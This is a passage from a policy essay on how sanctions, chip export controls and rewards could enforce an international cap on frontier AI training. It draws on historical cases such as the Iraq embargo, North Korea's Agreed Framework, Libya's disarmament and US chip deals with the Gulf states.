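Researchers in the 1950s hoped whole populations could help verify disarmament. *Inspection for Disarmament*, a 1958 study edited by the American economist Seymour Melman, discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report secret weapons work to an international body. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the 1990s under the name *societal verification*. He wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons to require every country to pass a law making such reports a citizen's right and duty.

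A law protecting people who report violations would help most in countries with independent courts, where people need it least. There, it could protect an engineer from dismissal or prosecution. The Soviet constitution of 1977 promised freedom of speech, but the authorities still imprisoned members of the Moscow Helsinki Group. A legal duty to report violations would be equally weak if the government had ordered the violations.

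An order from the top to report violations may be more effective, as long as the leader means it. Scher gives the example of James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's legal powers. Their reports filled almost 700 pages. Schlesinger wanted the information because he had just learned of embarrassing operations that others had kept from him. Xi Jinping could issue a similar order to find out whether a provincial lab was breaking a cap, but it would not uncover a training run he had approved himself.

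Citizens of freer countries can do some of the inspection from abroad. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the desert of Gansu province. They needed no permission from Beijing and put no Chinese citizen in danger. The same method could reveal a very large data centre while it was being built, though someone inside would still have to say what it was for.

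## Penalties and who pays for them

Even if other governments catch a regime cheating and penalize it, the regime may still gain from cheating because the harm falls on other people. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, describes two ways economic pain can change a government's policy. The government may decide the policy isn't worth the harm, or its citizens may suffer so much that they force it to concede or overthrow it. Neither works if the ruling group suffers little and the citizens who suffer most have no power over it.

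### How a ruling group avoids the cost

Rhodesia's white-minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, and the United Nations responded with trade sanctions. Black Rhodesians' incomes fell while the white standard of living rose. Pape argues that a loss of trade hurts unskilled workers most because there are so many of them. Skilled workers usually have more political influence, so a government under sanctions protects their incomes, partly at everyone else's expense.

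Scarcity can even make a ruling group richer. Suppose an embargo costs a country $10 billion a year, and companies belonging to the ruling group bear $1 billion of that. If the group also earns $700 million from smuggling it controls, its net loss is $300 million, or 3 per cent of the country's loss. The share of the penalty that the group feels, which is s in the rough condition for compliance, is then only 0.03. If the group earned $1.2 billion from smuggling, it would profit from the embargo and have a reason to prolong it.

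A. R. Oryoie's study of Iranian households found that sanctions cost wealthier groups more than poorer ones. But a wealthy importer in Tehran may have no influence over the government, while a Revolutionary Guard commander with a smuggling business may have a great deal.

Rulers can also blame foreigners for the hardship. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure a lot rather than give in to outsiders, and that pressure from abroad often makes even an unpopular government look more legitimate. He points out that bombing badly damaged the economies of North Korea and North Vietnam without turning their populations against their rulers, and sanctions seldom do as much damage.

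### How often sanctions work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2000. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target's policy moved in the desired direction and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. An episode in which the target gave way completely, but mostly for other reasons, would score 4 × 2 = 8 and count as a failure. Some episodes had several targets or aims, so the final count has 204 entries.

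| Aim of the sanctions | Entries | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

Sanctions succeeded against 47 per cent of democracies but only 28 per cent of autocracies. The success rate was 46 per cent where relations had been cordial and 19 per cent where they had been hostile, and seven of the nine successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. American sanctions to make China give up a frontier AI project would be less likely to succeed because the demand is major and China is both an autocracy and a rival.

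Pape thought even these modest results were overstated. He re-examined the 1990 edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the 40 to force, including foreign-backed coups, and found no meaningful concession in eight. He classed six as trade disputes and could not decide on three. That left five successes, or about 4 per cent of the 115 cases.

Three of the five successes Pape counted concerned small matters, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British nationals in 1933. The case most like a limit on AI is South Korea's decision in the 1970s to cancel a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, under pressure from the United States and Canada. Pape counted it as a success only because he lacked firm evidence for other explanations. South Korea was also an ally that relied on American protection.

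Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the study's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They differ partly because they ask different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can replace force, so he gives them no credit when force decided the matter, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped. Pape's question is more relevant to an AI agreement between nuclear powers, since neither power would want to fight a war over a training run.

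Pape also found little sign that heavier sanctions work better. Of the eight cases where the target lost at least 4.6 per cent of its national income, he counted one clear success, Nepal, and one uncertain case, Lesotho. Those two countries had the smallest losses of the eight.

Both studies mostly examine attempts to reverse something a government has already done or firmly decided to do. Deterring a regime from breaking an AI agreement would be easier, because the regime would know about the penalty before it had committed money and prestige to cheating. Successful threats can also go unrecorded, so neither 4 nor 34 per cent is a good estimate of how often such a penalty would deter. The figures are a better guide to what penalties would achieve after deterrence failed, which is usually little.

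#### Which autocrats lose power

In a 2010 article, Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army to constrain them, more likely to fall, including by coup. Sanctions had little effect on how long leaders of single-party and military regimes stayed in power. The study used data on sanctions and authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997, and adjusted for the fact that governments don't choose targets at random.

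Their explanation fits selectorate theory. A personalist ruler buys loyalty with money that often comes from foreign aid and taxes on trade, and sanctions cut off both. A ruling party can raise other taxes and use the money to reward supporters and repress opponents. This makes sanctions a less promising way to threaten China's leadership. Xi Jinping's rule has become more personal, but he still has a party of about 100 million members and a large domestic tax base.

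#### Aiming at the people responsible

*Targeted sanctions* penalize named people, companies or goods instead of a whole economy. They include frozen bank accounts, travel bans and arms embargoes. In principle, they solve the problem that the ruling group may feel only a small share of the harm from broader sanctions. If the group feels a twentieth of the harm from a 100-unit embargo, a travel ban that does 5 units of harm, all of it to the group, deters it just as much and spares other citizens.

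The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, examined 63 episodes of UN targeted sanctions and judged in 2016 that the sanctions achieved their purposes 22 per cent of the time. They changed a target's behaviour in only about a tenth of episodes, and more often limited what the target could do by cutting off money or weapons.

A regime can also compensate its supporters for their losses. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema studied Russian companies after the 2014 sanctions and found that sanctioned companies lost considerably more revenue and staff than similar companies that weren't sanctioned. The sanctioned companies that the Russian government considered strategic did better than the others, apparently because the government protected them. The state budget funds this protection, so taxpayers can end up paying part of a penalty aimed at an oligarch.

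Efforts to spare ordinary citizens can also weaken the pressure on their government. In 1988 the United States tried to force out Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, without permanently damaging the country's economy. Hufbauer and colleagues describe how the United States imposed sanctions gradually and then granted repeated exemptions. Noriega stayed in power until American troops removed him.

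### Iraq under embargo, 1990–2003

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it, except for medicine and, in some circumstances, food. The embargo did not get Iraq to leave Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. The Council then kept the embargo in place to make Iraq give up its banned weapons. By Pape's figures, the embargo cut Iraq's national income by 48 per cent for more than five years, and the regime did not give in.

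Iraq's government introduced food rations soon after the embargo began. The rations prevented a good deal of hunger, but they also made most families depend on the state for food, which gave them one more reason not to anger it. In 1991 the UN Security Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam Hussein refused, calling the conditions an attack on Iraq's sovereignty. His own household had enough to eat, and he did not accept a revised offer until 1996.

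#### Oil-for-food and the kickbacks

Under the oil-for-food programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN spent most of the money on humanitarian supplies. This should have kept the cash away from the regime. But Iraq insisted on choosing its own buyers and suppliers, and the Security Council agreed.

If a company wanted to sell Iraq $10 million worth of wheat, Iraqi officials would tell it to write a contract for $11 million. The UN account would pay the full amount, and the company would pass the extra $1 million to the Iraqi government, often disguised as a fee for transport or service. This turned money reserved for Iraqi citizens' food into money the regime could spend as it liked. The regime also sold oil slightly below the market price and had buyers pay it a secret surcharge.

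The UN appointed Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to investigate. His final report, the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), traced payments under the oil and humanitarian contracts. According to a United Nations press release on the report, more than 2,000 companies were involved in bribes and kickbacks, and the regime took nearly $2 billion from the $64 billion programme. Most of that money came from the humanitarian contracts.

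Iraq also used contracts to win support abroad. The report, as quoted by the Indian magazine Frontline, found that Iraq had awarded them "on the basis of political preference". Companies from Russia, France and China did well, and all three countries had a veto in the Security Council. Saddam was giving foreigners who might help end the embargo the kind of private goods that a ruler normally gives to supporters at home.

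Iraq made more money by smuggling oil outside the programme than it did from the kickbacks. The inquiry estimated that smuggling earned Iraq about $11 billion during the embargo, with much of the oil going to Jordan, Turkey and Syria. The Council knew about some of this trade, and the United States tolerated sales to Jordan and Turkey because both were allies. UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005) reports that Volcker blamed the UN's staff, its member states and the Council.

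#### The child deaths that later surveys could not find

The most famous charge against the embargo on Iraq was that it killed half a million children. The charge rested mainly on a 1999 survey that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, carried out with the Iraqi government. The survey found that in the areas under Saddam's control, deaths among children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s.

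Researchers disagreed about the total even then. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a paper on Iraqi children's health, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths between 1991 and 1998 and another of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996.

After the American invasion, researchers interviewed Iraqi mothers about the same years in several large surveys and found no such surge in child deaths. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 results. Child deaths were the government's best argument against the embargo, and it controlled the officials who helped conduct the interviews.

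Even after the correction, there is evidence that the embargo did harm. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis suggesting that money for health care fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s, and describes widespread malnutrition and dirty water. It also reports that income per head had already fallen by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, so the embargo did not cause all of the poverty that visitors saw in the 1990s.

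The embargo on Iraq did little to change Saddam Hussein's mind, and it seriously harmed people who had no say in his decisions. Despite smuggling, it worked fairly well at denying him money and parts, which made it hard for Iraq to rebuild the weapons it had destroyed.

### Withholding chips and computing power

Pape distinguishes ordinary sanctions from a *strategic embargo*, which denies an adversary particular goods to delay its military progress. Such an embargo doesn't need to hurt anyone enough to change their mind. American controls on AI chips fit this description, so the low success rates for sanctions don't apply to them directly.

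Withholding chips can lower G, the gain from cheating in the compliance condition, as well as impose a penalty. A regime that would gain 10 by cheating and expects to lose 5 will cheat. If withholding chips would halve what its lab could achieve with a forbidden model, the gain falls to 5 and the regime just about complies, even if nobody in the ruling group feels any poorer.

A chip ban also hurts the labs themselves, whereas a ban on Chinese textiles would hurt factory workers who had nothing to do with a secret training run. But a government that directs its labs could protect the project it cares about most by giving it chips taken from universities, hospitals and online shops, just as Rhodesia's government protected white incomes under sanctions.

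Withholding new chips would do much more to keep a country from building the largest models than to hold it to a strict limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, working at 40 per cent efficiency, would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days. Chinese companies already own far more chips than that, so an embargo on new ones could not stop China from breaking a cap that low. A run a thousand times larger would take the same cluster about eight years.

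Penalties also take effect at different speeds. Cutting off chip sales works slowly because the chips a lab has already bought keep running for years. A cloud company needs only minutes to cut off a customer who rents its chips, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that access to a finished model can end within hours. But losing access to American models would hurt a Chinese lab less than losing chips, since it could use Chinese models instead.

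### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire, the strongest advocate of using chips as leverage, made his case shortly before Trump and Xi met in May 2026. He thinks China is unlikely to negotiate seriously about AI safety while it believes it can catch up with the United States and does not fear reprisal. He recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

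McGuire sees three options. The United States could relax its export controls and hope that a stronger China behaves well. It could wait for a disaster to change minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but they signed their first two nuclear agreements within nine months of it. Or the United States could tighten controls until China fell so far behind that it wanted limits on American AI for its own protection. McGuire recommends tightening controls, together with a dialogue that covers safety but excludes export controls.

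He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and thinks that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He says that AI models double in capability every four months. If that held for both countries, American models would be four times as capable as Chinese ones with an eight-month lead, and 64 times as capable with a 24-month lead. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms.

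A country with a fiftieth of the computing power should be more than eight months behind. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues report, making up a fifty-fold shortage would take about three and a half years. McGuire argues that the gap is smaller because China doesn't rely on its own chips. It buys American ones, rents them through the cloud, smuggles them, and copies American models by distillation. If he is right, closing these loopholes could slow China a great deal, but tighter controls would achieve less than he expects if Chinese labs are instead simply good at using limited computing power efficiently.

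#### The objections

The usual reply is that pressure speeds up self-sufficiency. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, but under an embargo it has to use them, and its money and engineers help Huawei improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He had billions of dollars at stake, but the figures show Chinese firms finding other suppliers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales that July by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

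Self-sufficiency makes a country harder to punish, because others can punish it only by withholding something it still needs. Suppose China would lose 100 if its chip imports were cut off completely, its rulers would bear a fifth of that loss, and the chance of punishment is one-half. The rulers' expected loss is 10, enough to deter them if they would gain 10 by cheating. Once China makes half of its own chips, it would lose only 50 from the cut-off, and the rulers' expected loss would fall to 5, too little to deter them.

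McGuire could answer that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. The United States and its allies can also withhold the machines that make chips, which slows China's progress toward self-sufficiency. The Netherlands has never let China buy the most advanced of these machines. Selling chips while withholding the machines would keep China dependent for longest, though the chips would strengthen its labs in the meantime.

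A threat works only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than it is now. If Washington has already cut China off from every chip, cloud service and model, it can't use those cutoffs to punish China for breaking an agreement. McGuire expects fear of American retaliation, backed by better AI, to deter China instead. That fear could make China comply, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that they won't be safe until they catch up.

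A large lead would also weaken the American incentive to accept an agreement. McGuire expects Beijing to see value in an agreement that put even modest limits on the United States, but he doesn't explain why an American president would accept those limits with a two-year lead.

#### Controls and Chinese output so far

The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. The Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, and the administration reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a quarter of the revenue, and a rule in January 2026 set the conditions. The restriction on remote access in November 2026 narrowed one of the loopholes on McGuire's list.

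Beijing has its own reasons to limit the chip trade. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip even after Washington had allowed its sale. A government that turns down foreign chips to support its own industry accepts slower progress at first, but becomes harder to punish later.

Chinese AI chip production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Nvidia sells millions of more powerful chips, so Huawei could meet its target and still fall further behind, which is consistent with McGuire's 2 per cent figure. The United States therefore probably has leverage over China's largest training runs for the next few years, though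 tightening and relaxing export controls both reduce that leverage, in different ways.

### From diplomacy to disruption

The penalties in the draft by Scher and colleagues rise in steps. Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment come first, mainly against countries that have not joined. If a country is found to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members try diplomacy first, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, they may use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

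Early steps such as sanctions work slowly. In the cases that Pape thought sanctions had won or might have won, success took 14 months on average, while a forbidden training run might take three. The draft worsens this problem by letting countries keep their AI chips in monitored buildings, so a government that openly quit could start training almost at once. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of keeping the chips, but they judged that giving up today's AI would be too great a sacrifice.

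Disruption could mean sabotage or bombing, and both have precedents in nuclear non-proliferation. Around 2010, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site, which delayed the programme but didn't end it. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's nuclear programme had been drifting until the attack, which led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined one.

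Iraq, which owned Osirak, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American attack on a data centre in Guizhou, or a Chinese one in Texas, could start a war far worse than most violations, so neither government would easily believe the threat. If a penalty would do 10,000 units of harm but has only a one in 10,000 chance of being carried out, its expected harm is 1 unit. The threat of attack is therefore credible mainly against weaker countries, such as a Gulf state whose investment fund owned a forbidden lab.

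If the United States or China cheated, the other could respond only by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to compare the risk of a secret rival project with the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The citizens of both countries would bear that second risk, including those whose government had complied.

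### Who could punish the United States

International bodies usually can't punish a great power. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. China could also veto any resolution against it.

Trade penalties have sometimes worked better. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them the next year. The European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods and chose many of them, including Florida's citrus fruit, because they came from states that Bush needed for re-election. He dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003. American companies that used steel had also wanted them dropped, so the European threat was not the only cause. The threat was still a good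 example of a targeted sanction, because it was aimed at the president's winning coalition.

In 2018 China tried to penalize Trump's supporters by putting tariffs on American soybeans, which come largely from states that had voted for him. His administration then paid farmers more than $20 billion in compensation. Democracies, too, can shift the cost of a penalty, in this case from the president's supporters to taxpayers in general.

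China's strongest leverage is probably its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its technology export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China announced broad limits on rare earth exports. These limits led the United States to suspend its new restrictions for a year, in exchange for China doing the same, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month.

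This dependence will shrink as the United States and its allies open mines and refineries, just as China's need for American chips will shrink. America's allies could in theory also apply pressure, since American labs use chips made in Taiwan on Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch government would be reluctant to damage its most important alliance over a training run.

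McGuire sees it as an advantage that China would have little leverage in negotiating his plan, but this is a drawback for American citizens who want a limit on AI. If nobody abroad can punish their government for breaking an agreement, only courts, Congress and voters can hold it to the limit. A later president could find them easier to ignore than a foreign penalty such as a magnet shortage.

### When a penalty keeps countries out

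Heavier penalties may deter more cheating, but they may also discourage countries from joining, because even an honest government has to consider that inspectors might wrongly accuse it.

Suppose a ruling group gains 6 from belonging to an agreement, would gain another 10 by cheating, and bears 30 per cent of any penalty. It faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it cheats and a 5 per cent chance if it complies, so cheating raises the risk by 45 percentage points.

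| Penalty for the country | Extra expected loss from cheating | Expected loss from false accusation | What the regime does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.75 | 0.75 | Joins and cheats |
| 100 | 13.5 | 1.5 | Joins and complies |
| 500 | 67.5 | 7.5 | Stays out |

Any penalty between about 74 and 400 would work in this example. Better inspections widen the range. If the chance of a false accusation fell to 2.5 per cent, the regime would still join with a penalty of nearly 800.

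A member can also leave before a penalty takes effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada's emissions were far above its target in December 2011, when it announced its withdrawal. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this problem by penalising outsiders. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out was costly too. Every country eventually joined, although cheap substitutes for the chemicals also helped. The export controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues follow the same principle. They would put real pressure on most countries but much less on the United States or China, so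 the draft depends on both of them already wanting an agreement.

Penalties that reach the ruling group are hard to negotiate because the officials who negotiate an agreement would have to approve penalties on themselves, such as freezes on their own bank accounts. In the second row of the table, the group expects to lose 1.5 through false accusations. If negotiators redesigned the penalty so that the group felt all of it, that loss would rise to 5, nearly as much as membership is worth. Officials are likely to prefer tariffs, which fall mostly on other people and would therefore do less to stop them from cheating.

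## Rewards and who receives them

Officials who would refuse to approve penalties on themselves may readily accept rewards. A reward can also influence a government that is too powerful to punish. But a payment that satisfies a country's leaders may do nothing for anyone else, and it may help those leaders stay in power.

### Why a small coalition can be cheap to pay

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, model foreign aid as a trade in which a foreign government offers money and a leader adopts a policy her citizens dislike. She then has to compensate her winning coalition, the supporters she needs to stay in office. If the policy costs each person the equivalent of $50, a leader with 1,000 essential supporters needs $50,000 to compensate them, while a leader with 5 million needs $250 million. A leader with a large coalition also rewards it mainly with public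 goods, which are a poor way to compensate particular people.

In the model, both leaders gain from the trade and the donor's citizens don't lose. The recipient's citizens lose because they have to live with the policy while the money goes to the coalition.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on aid from the mostly rich democracies of the OECD between 1960 and 2001. Relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more, which makes sense if their leaders demand more aid in exchange for what they give donors. The tests suggested that donors had little humanitarian motive. These patterns fit the theory, but aid records don't show what a recipient gave in return.

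Unlike the concessions in the model, an AI limit might protect the recipient's citizens, so they could benefit from it even if they received none of the payment. The payment could still hurt them by strengthening their rulers. Several studies have found that aid helps autocrats stay in power, much as oil revenue does. This effect seems to have weakened since the Cold War, except in countries that donors consider strategically important.

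A small coalition is also cheap to compensate only if each member loses little from the policy. Chinese generals and technology executives might lose a great deal from a cap on AI training, and China is not poor enough to need aid. The theory is more useful for predicting how smaller autocracies would respond to an offer.

### Resources, status and survival

Rewards such as money, chips and computing power go first to whoever distributes them. A ministry that controls imported chips can send them to a police laboratory instead of a hospital. After a breach, a supplier can stop future deliveries and switch off computing power it rents out, but it can't easily recover what it has already delivered. Citizens would probably want a reward that brought them better medicine, but would have good reason to oppose one that was used for surveillance.

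A seat on a governing council mainly benefits the leaders who fill it, though it can carry real power. Under MIRI's draft agreement, for example, a council member could block inspections of its own labs. A seat with a veto is very hard to take away. The other members of the G8, an informal club, excluded Russia within weeks of its seizure of Crimea in 2014, but Russia still has its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Citizens might welcome a voice for their country, unless the prestige helped a brutal government look legitimate. Status seems to appeal to Beijing, which proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and wanted to base it in Shanghai.

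Some rulers most want assurance that foreigners won't overthrow them. Citizens would usually support a promise not to attack their country, since an attack would harm them too. They would have much less reason to support a promise to help the regime survive a revolt. A great power can easily withdraw either promise, and a regime that has already disarmed may be unable to punish the betrayal.

### North Korea's frozen reactors, 1994–2002

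In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon, where a reactor had produced fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October, in which North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant under international inspection and eventually dismantle them.

In return, an international consortium called KEDO was to build two light-water reactors of a South Korean design, which would be less useful for making weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, a critical review after six months, put the cost at about $4.5 billion, with South Korea expected to pay around half. Under the *Agreed Framework*, as reproduced in the Peace Agreements Database, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was finished, to replace the energy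 it had given up. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, lists the other American promises, including assurances against nuclear attack, lower trade barriers and steps towards full diplomatic relations.

| Promise | What had happened by late 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium production | It did so for eight years |
| North Korea carries out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which bans uranium enrichment | It secretly worked on enrichment |
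| North Korea receives 500,000 tons of oil a year | The oil came, often late |
| The first new reactor is ready by 2003 | It was unlikely to run before 2008 |
| The United States lowers trade barriers | It eased a few in 1995 and more in 2000 |
| Each country opens a liaison office in the other's capital | Neither did |

The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. KEDO suspended oil shipments the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, and it expelled the inspectors. It said in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

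The freeze was still valuable. American officials had expected the larger reactors that North Korea was building to produce plutonium for dozens of bombs, and North Korea never finished them. Paying in instalments also let the United States and its partners stop before they handed over a working reactor. But stopping the oil shipments removed one of North Korea's few reasons to keep the freeze. Each side could reasonably accuse the other of breaking its word, though the delay in building the promised reactors was a much less serious breach than North Korea's secret uranium enrichment.

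Heavy fuel oil was a sensible form of payment because power stations can burn it but tanks and lorries can't. However, it could still free some of the regime's own money for other uses. Famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, while the government gave priority to the army. The agreement did not require any help for the population. Nobody can say how much the oil helped the regime survive those years.

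### Libya's disarmament and Gaddafi's fall

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In October the two countries had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In January 2004 the United States flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents to Tennessee. Libya also began destroying its chemical weapons, though the government that replaced Gaddafi later found shells he had never declared.

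Gaddafi received most of what he wanted. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Western oil companies expanded their business in Libya, and the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council in 2008 and 2009. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued in 2005 that the deal depended on Washington giving up the aim of overthrowing him. This assurance was not a defence treaty, and it did not address what would happen if Libyans rebelled.

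Libyans rose up against Gaddafi in February 2011, and his forces fired on them. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with China and Russia abstaining. NATO's bombing helped the rebels win, and in October rebels killed Gaddafi after an air strike hit his convoy.

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first strikes that disarmament had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. But Libya's example may not have changed what either government did. North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fate gave it another argument for a policy it was already following. Iran accepted strict nuclear limits in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death.

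Gaddafi might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had kept his programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history of the Libyan programme describes years of mismanagement, and much of the equipment he surrendered was still in crates. But other rulers can see that giving up the programme didn't save him, whether or not a bomb would have. By 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while nobody had attacked North Korea, which had them.

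The Libyans who rebelled would not have wanted Western governments to guarantee Gaddafi's rule, although the civil wars that followed make it hard to say what most Libyans would have preferred. A guarantee strong enough to satisfy him might have required foreign governments to stand by while he killed his opponents.

A cap on AI training that limited both rivals equally would require less of this kind of trust, because it would prevent either from gaining a decisive lead. MIRI's draft would also let countries keep their chips, whereas Libya shipped its centrifuges abroad. Keeping the chips would make it easier for a regime that feared betrayal to sign.

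### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

Many proposals for sharing AI's benefits are modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises help with civil nuclear power to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own labs, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep AI chips from countries that might undermine the rules. The critic of *A Narrow Path* suggested offering China advanced chips with built-in controls, a prominent role in international research projects, and exclusive use of safety-tested models.

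In 2025, Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguished between sharing the resources to build AI, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Sharing access is probably the easiest to reconcile with a training cap. A clinic could use a medical model on a foreign company's servers without receiving chips that could train a forbidden one, and the company could cut off a military user without cutting off the clinic. But a supplier could pressure a government that relies on such a service, so the government may prefer to build its own.

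Sharing future profits would cost donors little at first, but the promise might have little value because a leader could leave office before any money arrived, and a company that had become immensely powerful might refuse to pay. The United States and China haven't agreed to share anything so far. Their September 2026 texts commit them only to exchange views on AI's benefits.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

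The closest working examples are American chip sales to the Gulf, though neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia accepted a limit on AI in return. The United States had largely blocked such exports because it feared the chips would reach China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the detailed terms.

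Each company is close to its country's rulers. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51 per cent of Humain and the state oil company Aramco owns 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

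#### What the UAE received

In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. A rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still need one. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had this status.

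The rule praises the UAE's export controls and its role in the war against Iran, in which the country had carried out dozens of air strikes. The chips were therefore partly a reward for military help. An American export control officer works in the UAE with local authorities to watch for diversion, but none of the published conditions limits how large a model G42 may train or protects residents from surveillance. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials considered ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, to be a spying tool for the Emirati government, which ToTok's founders denied.

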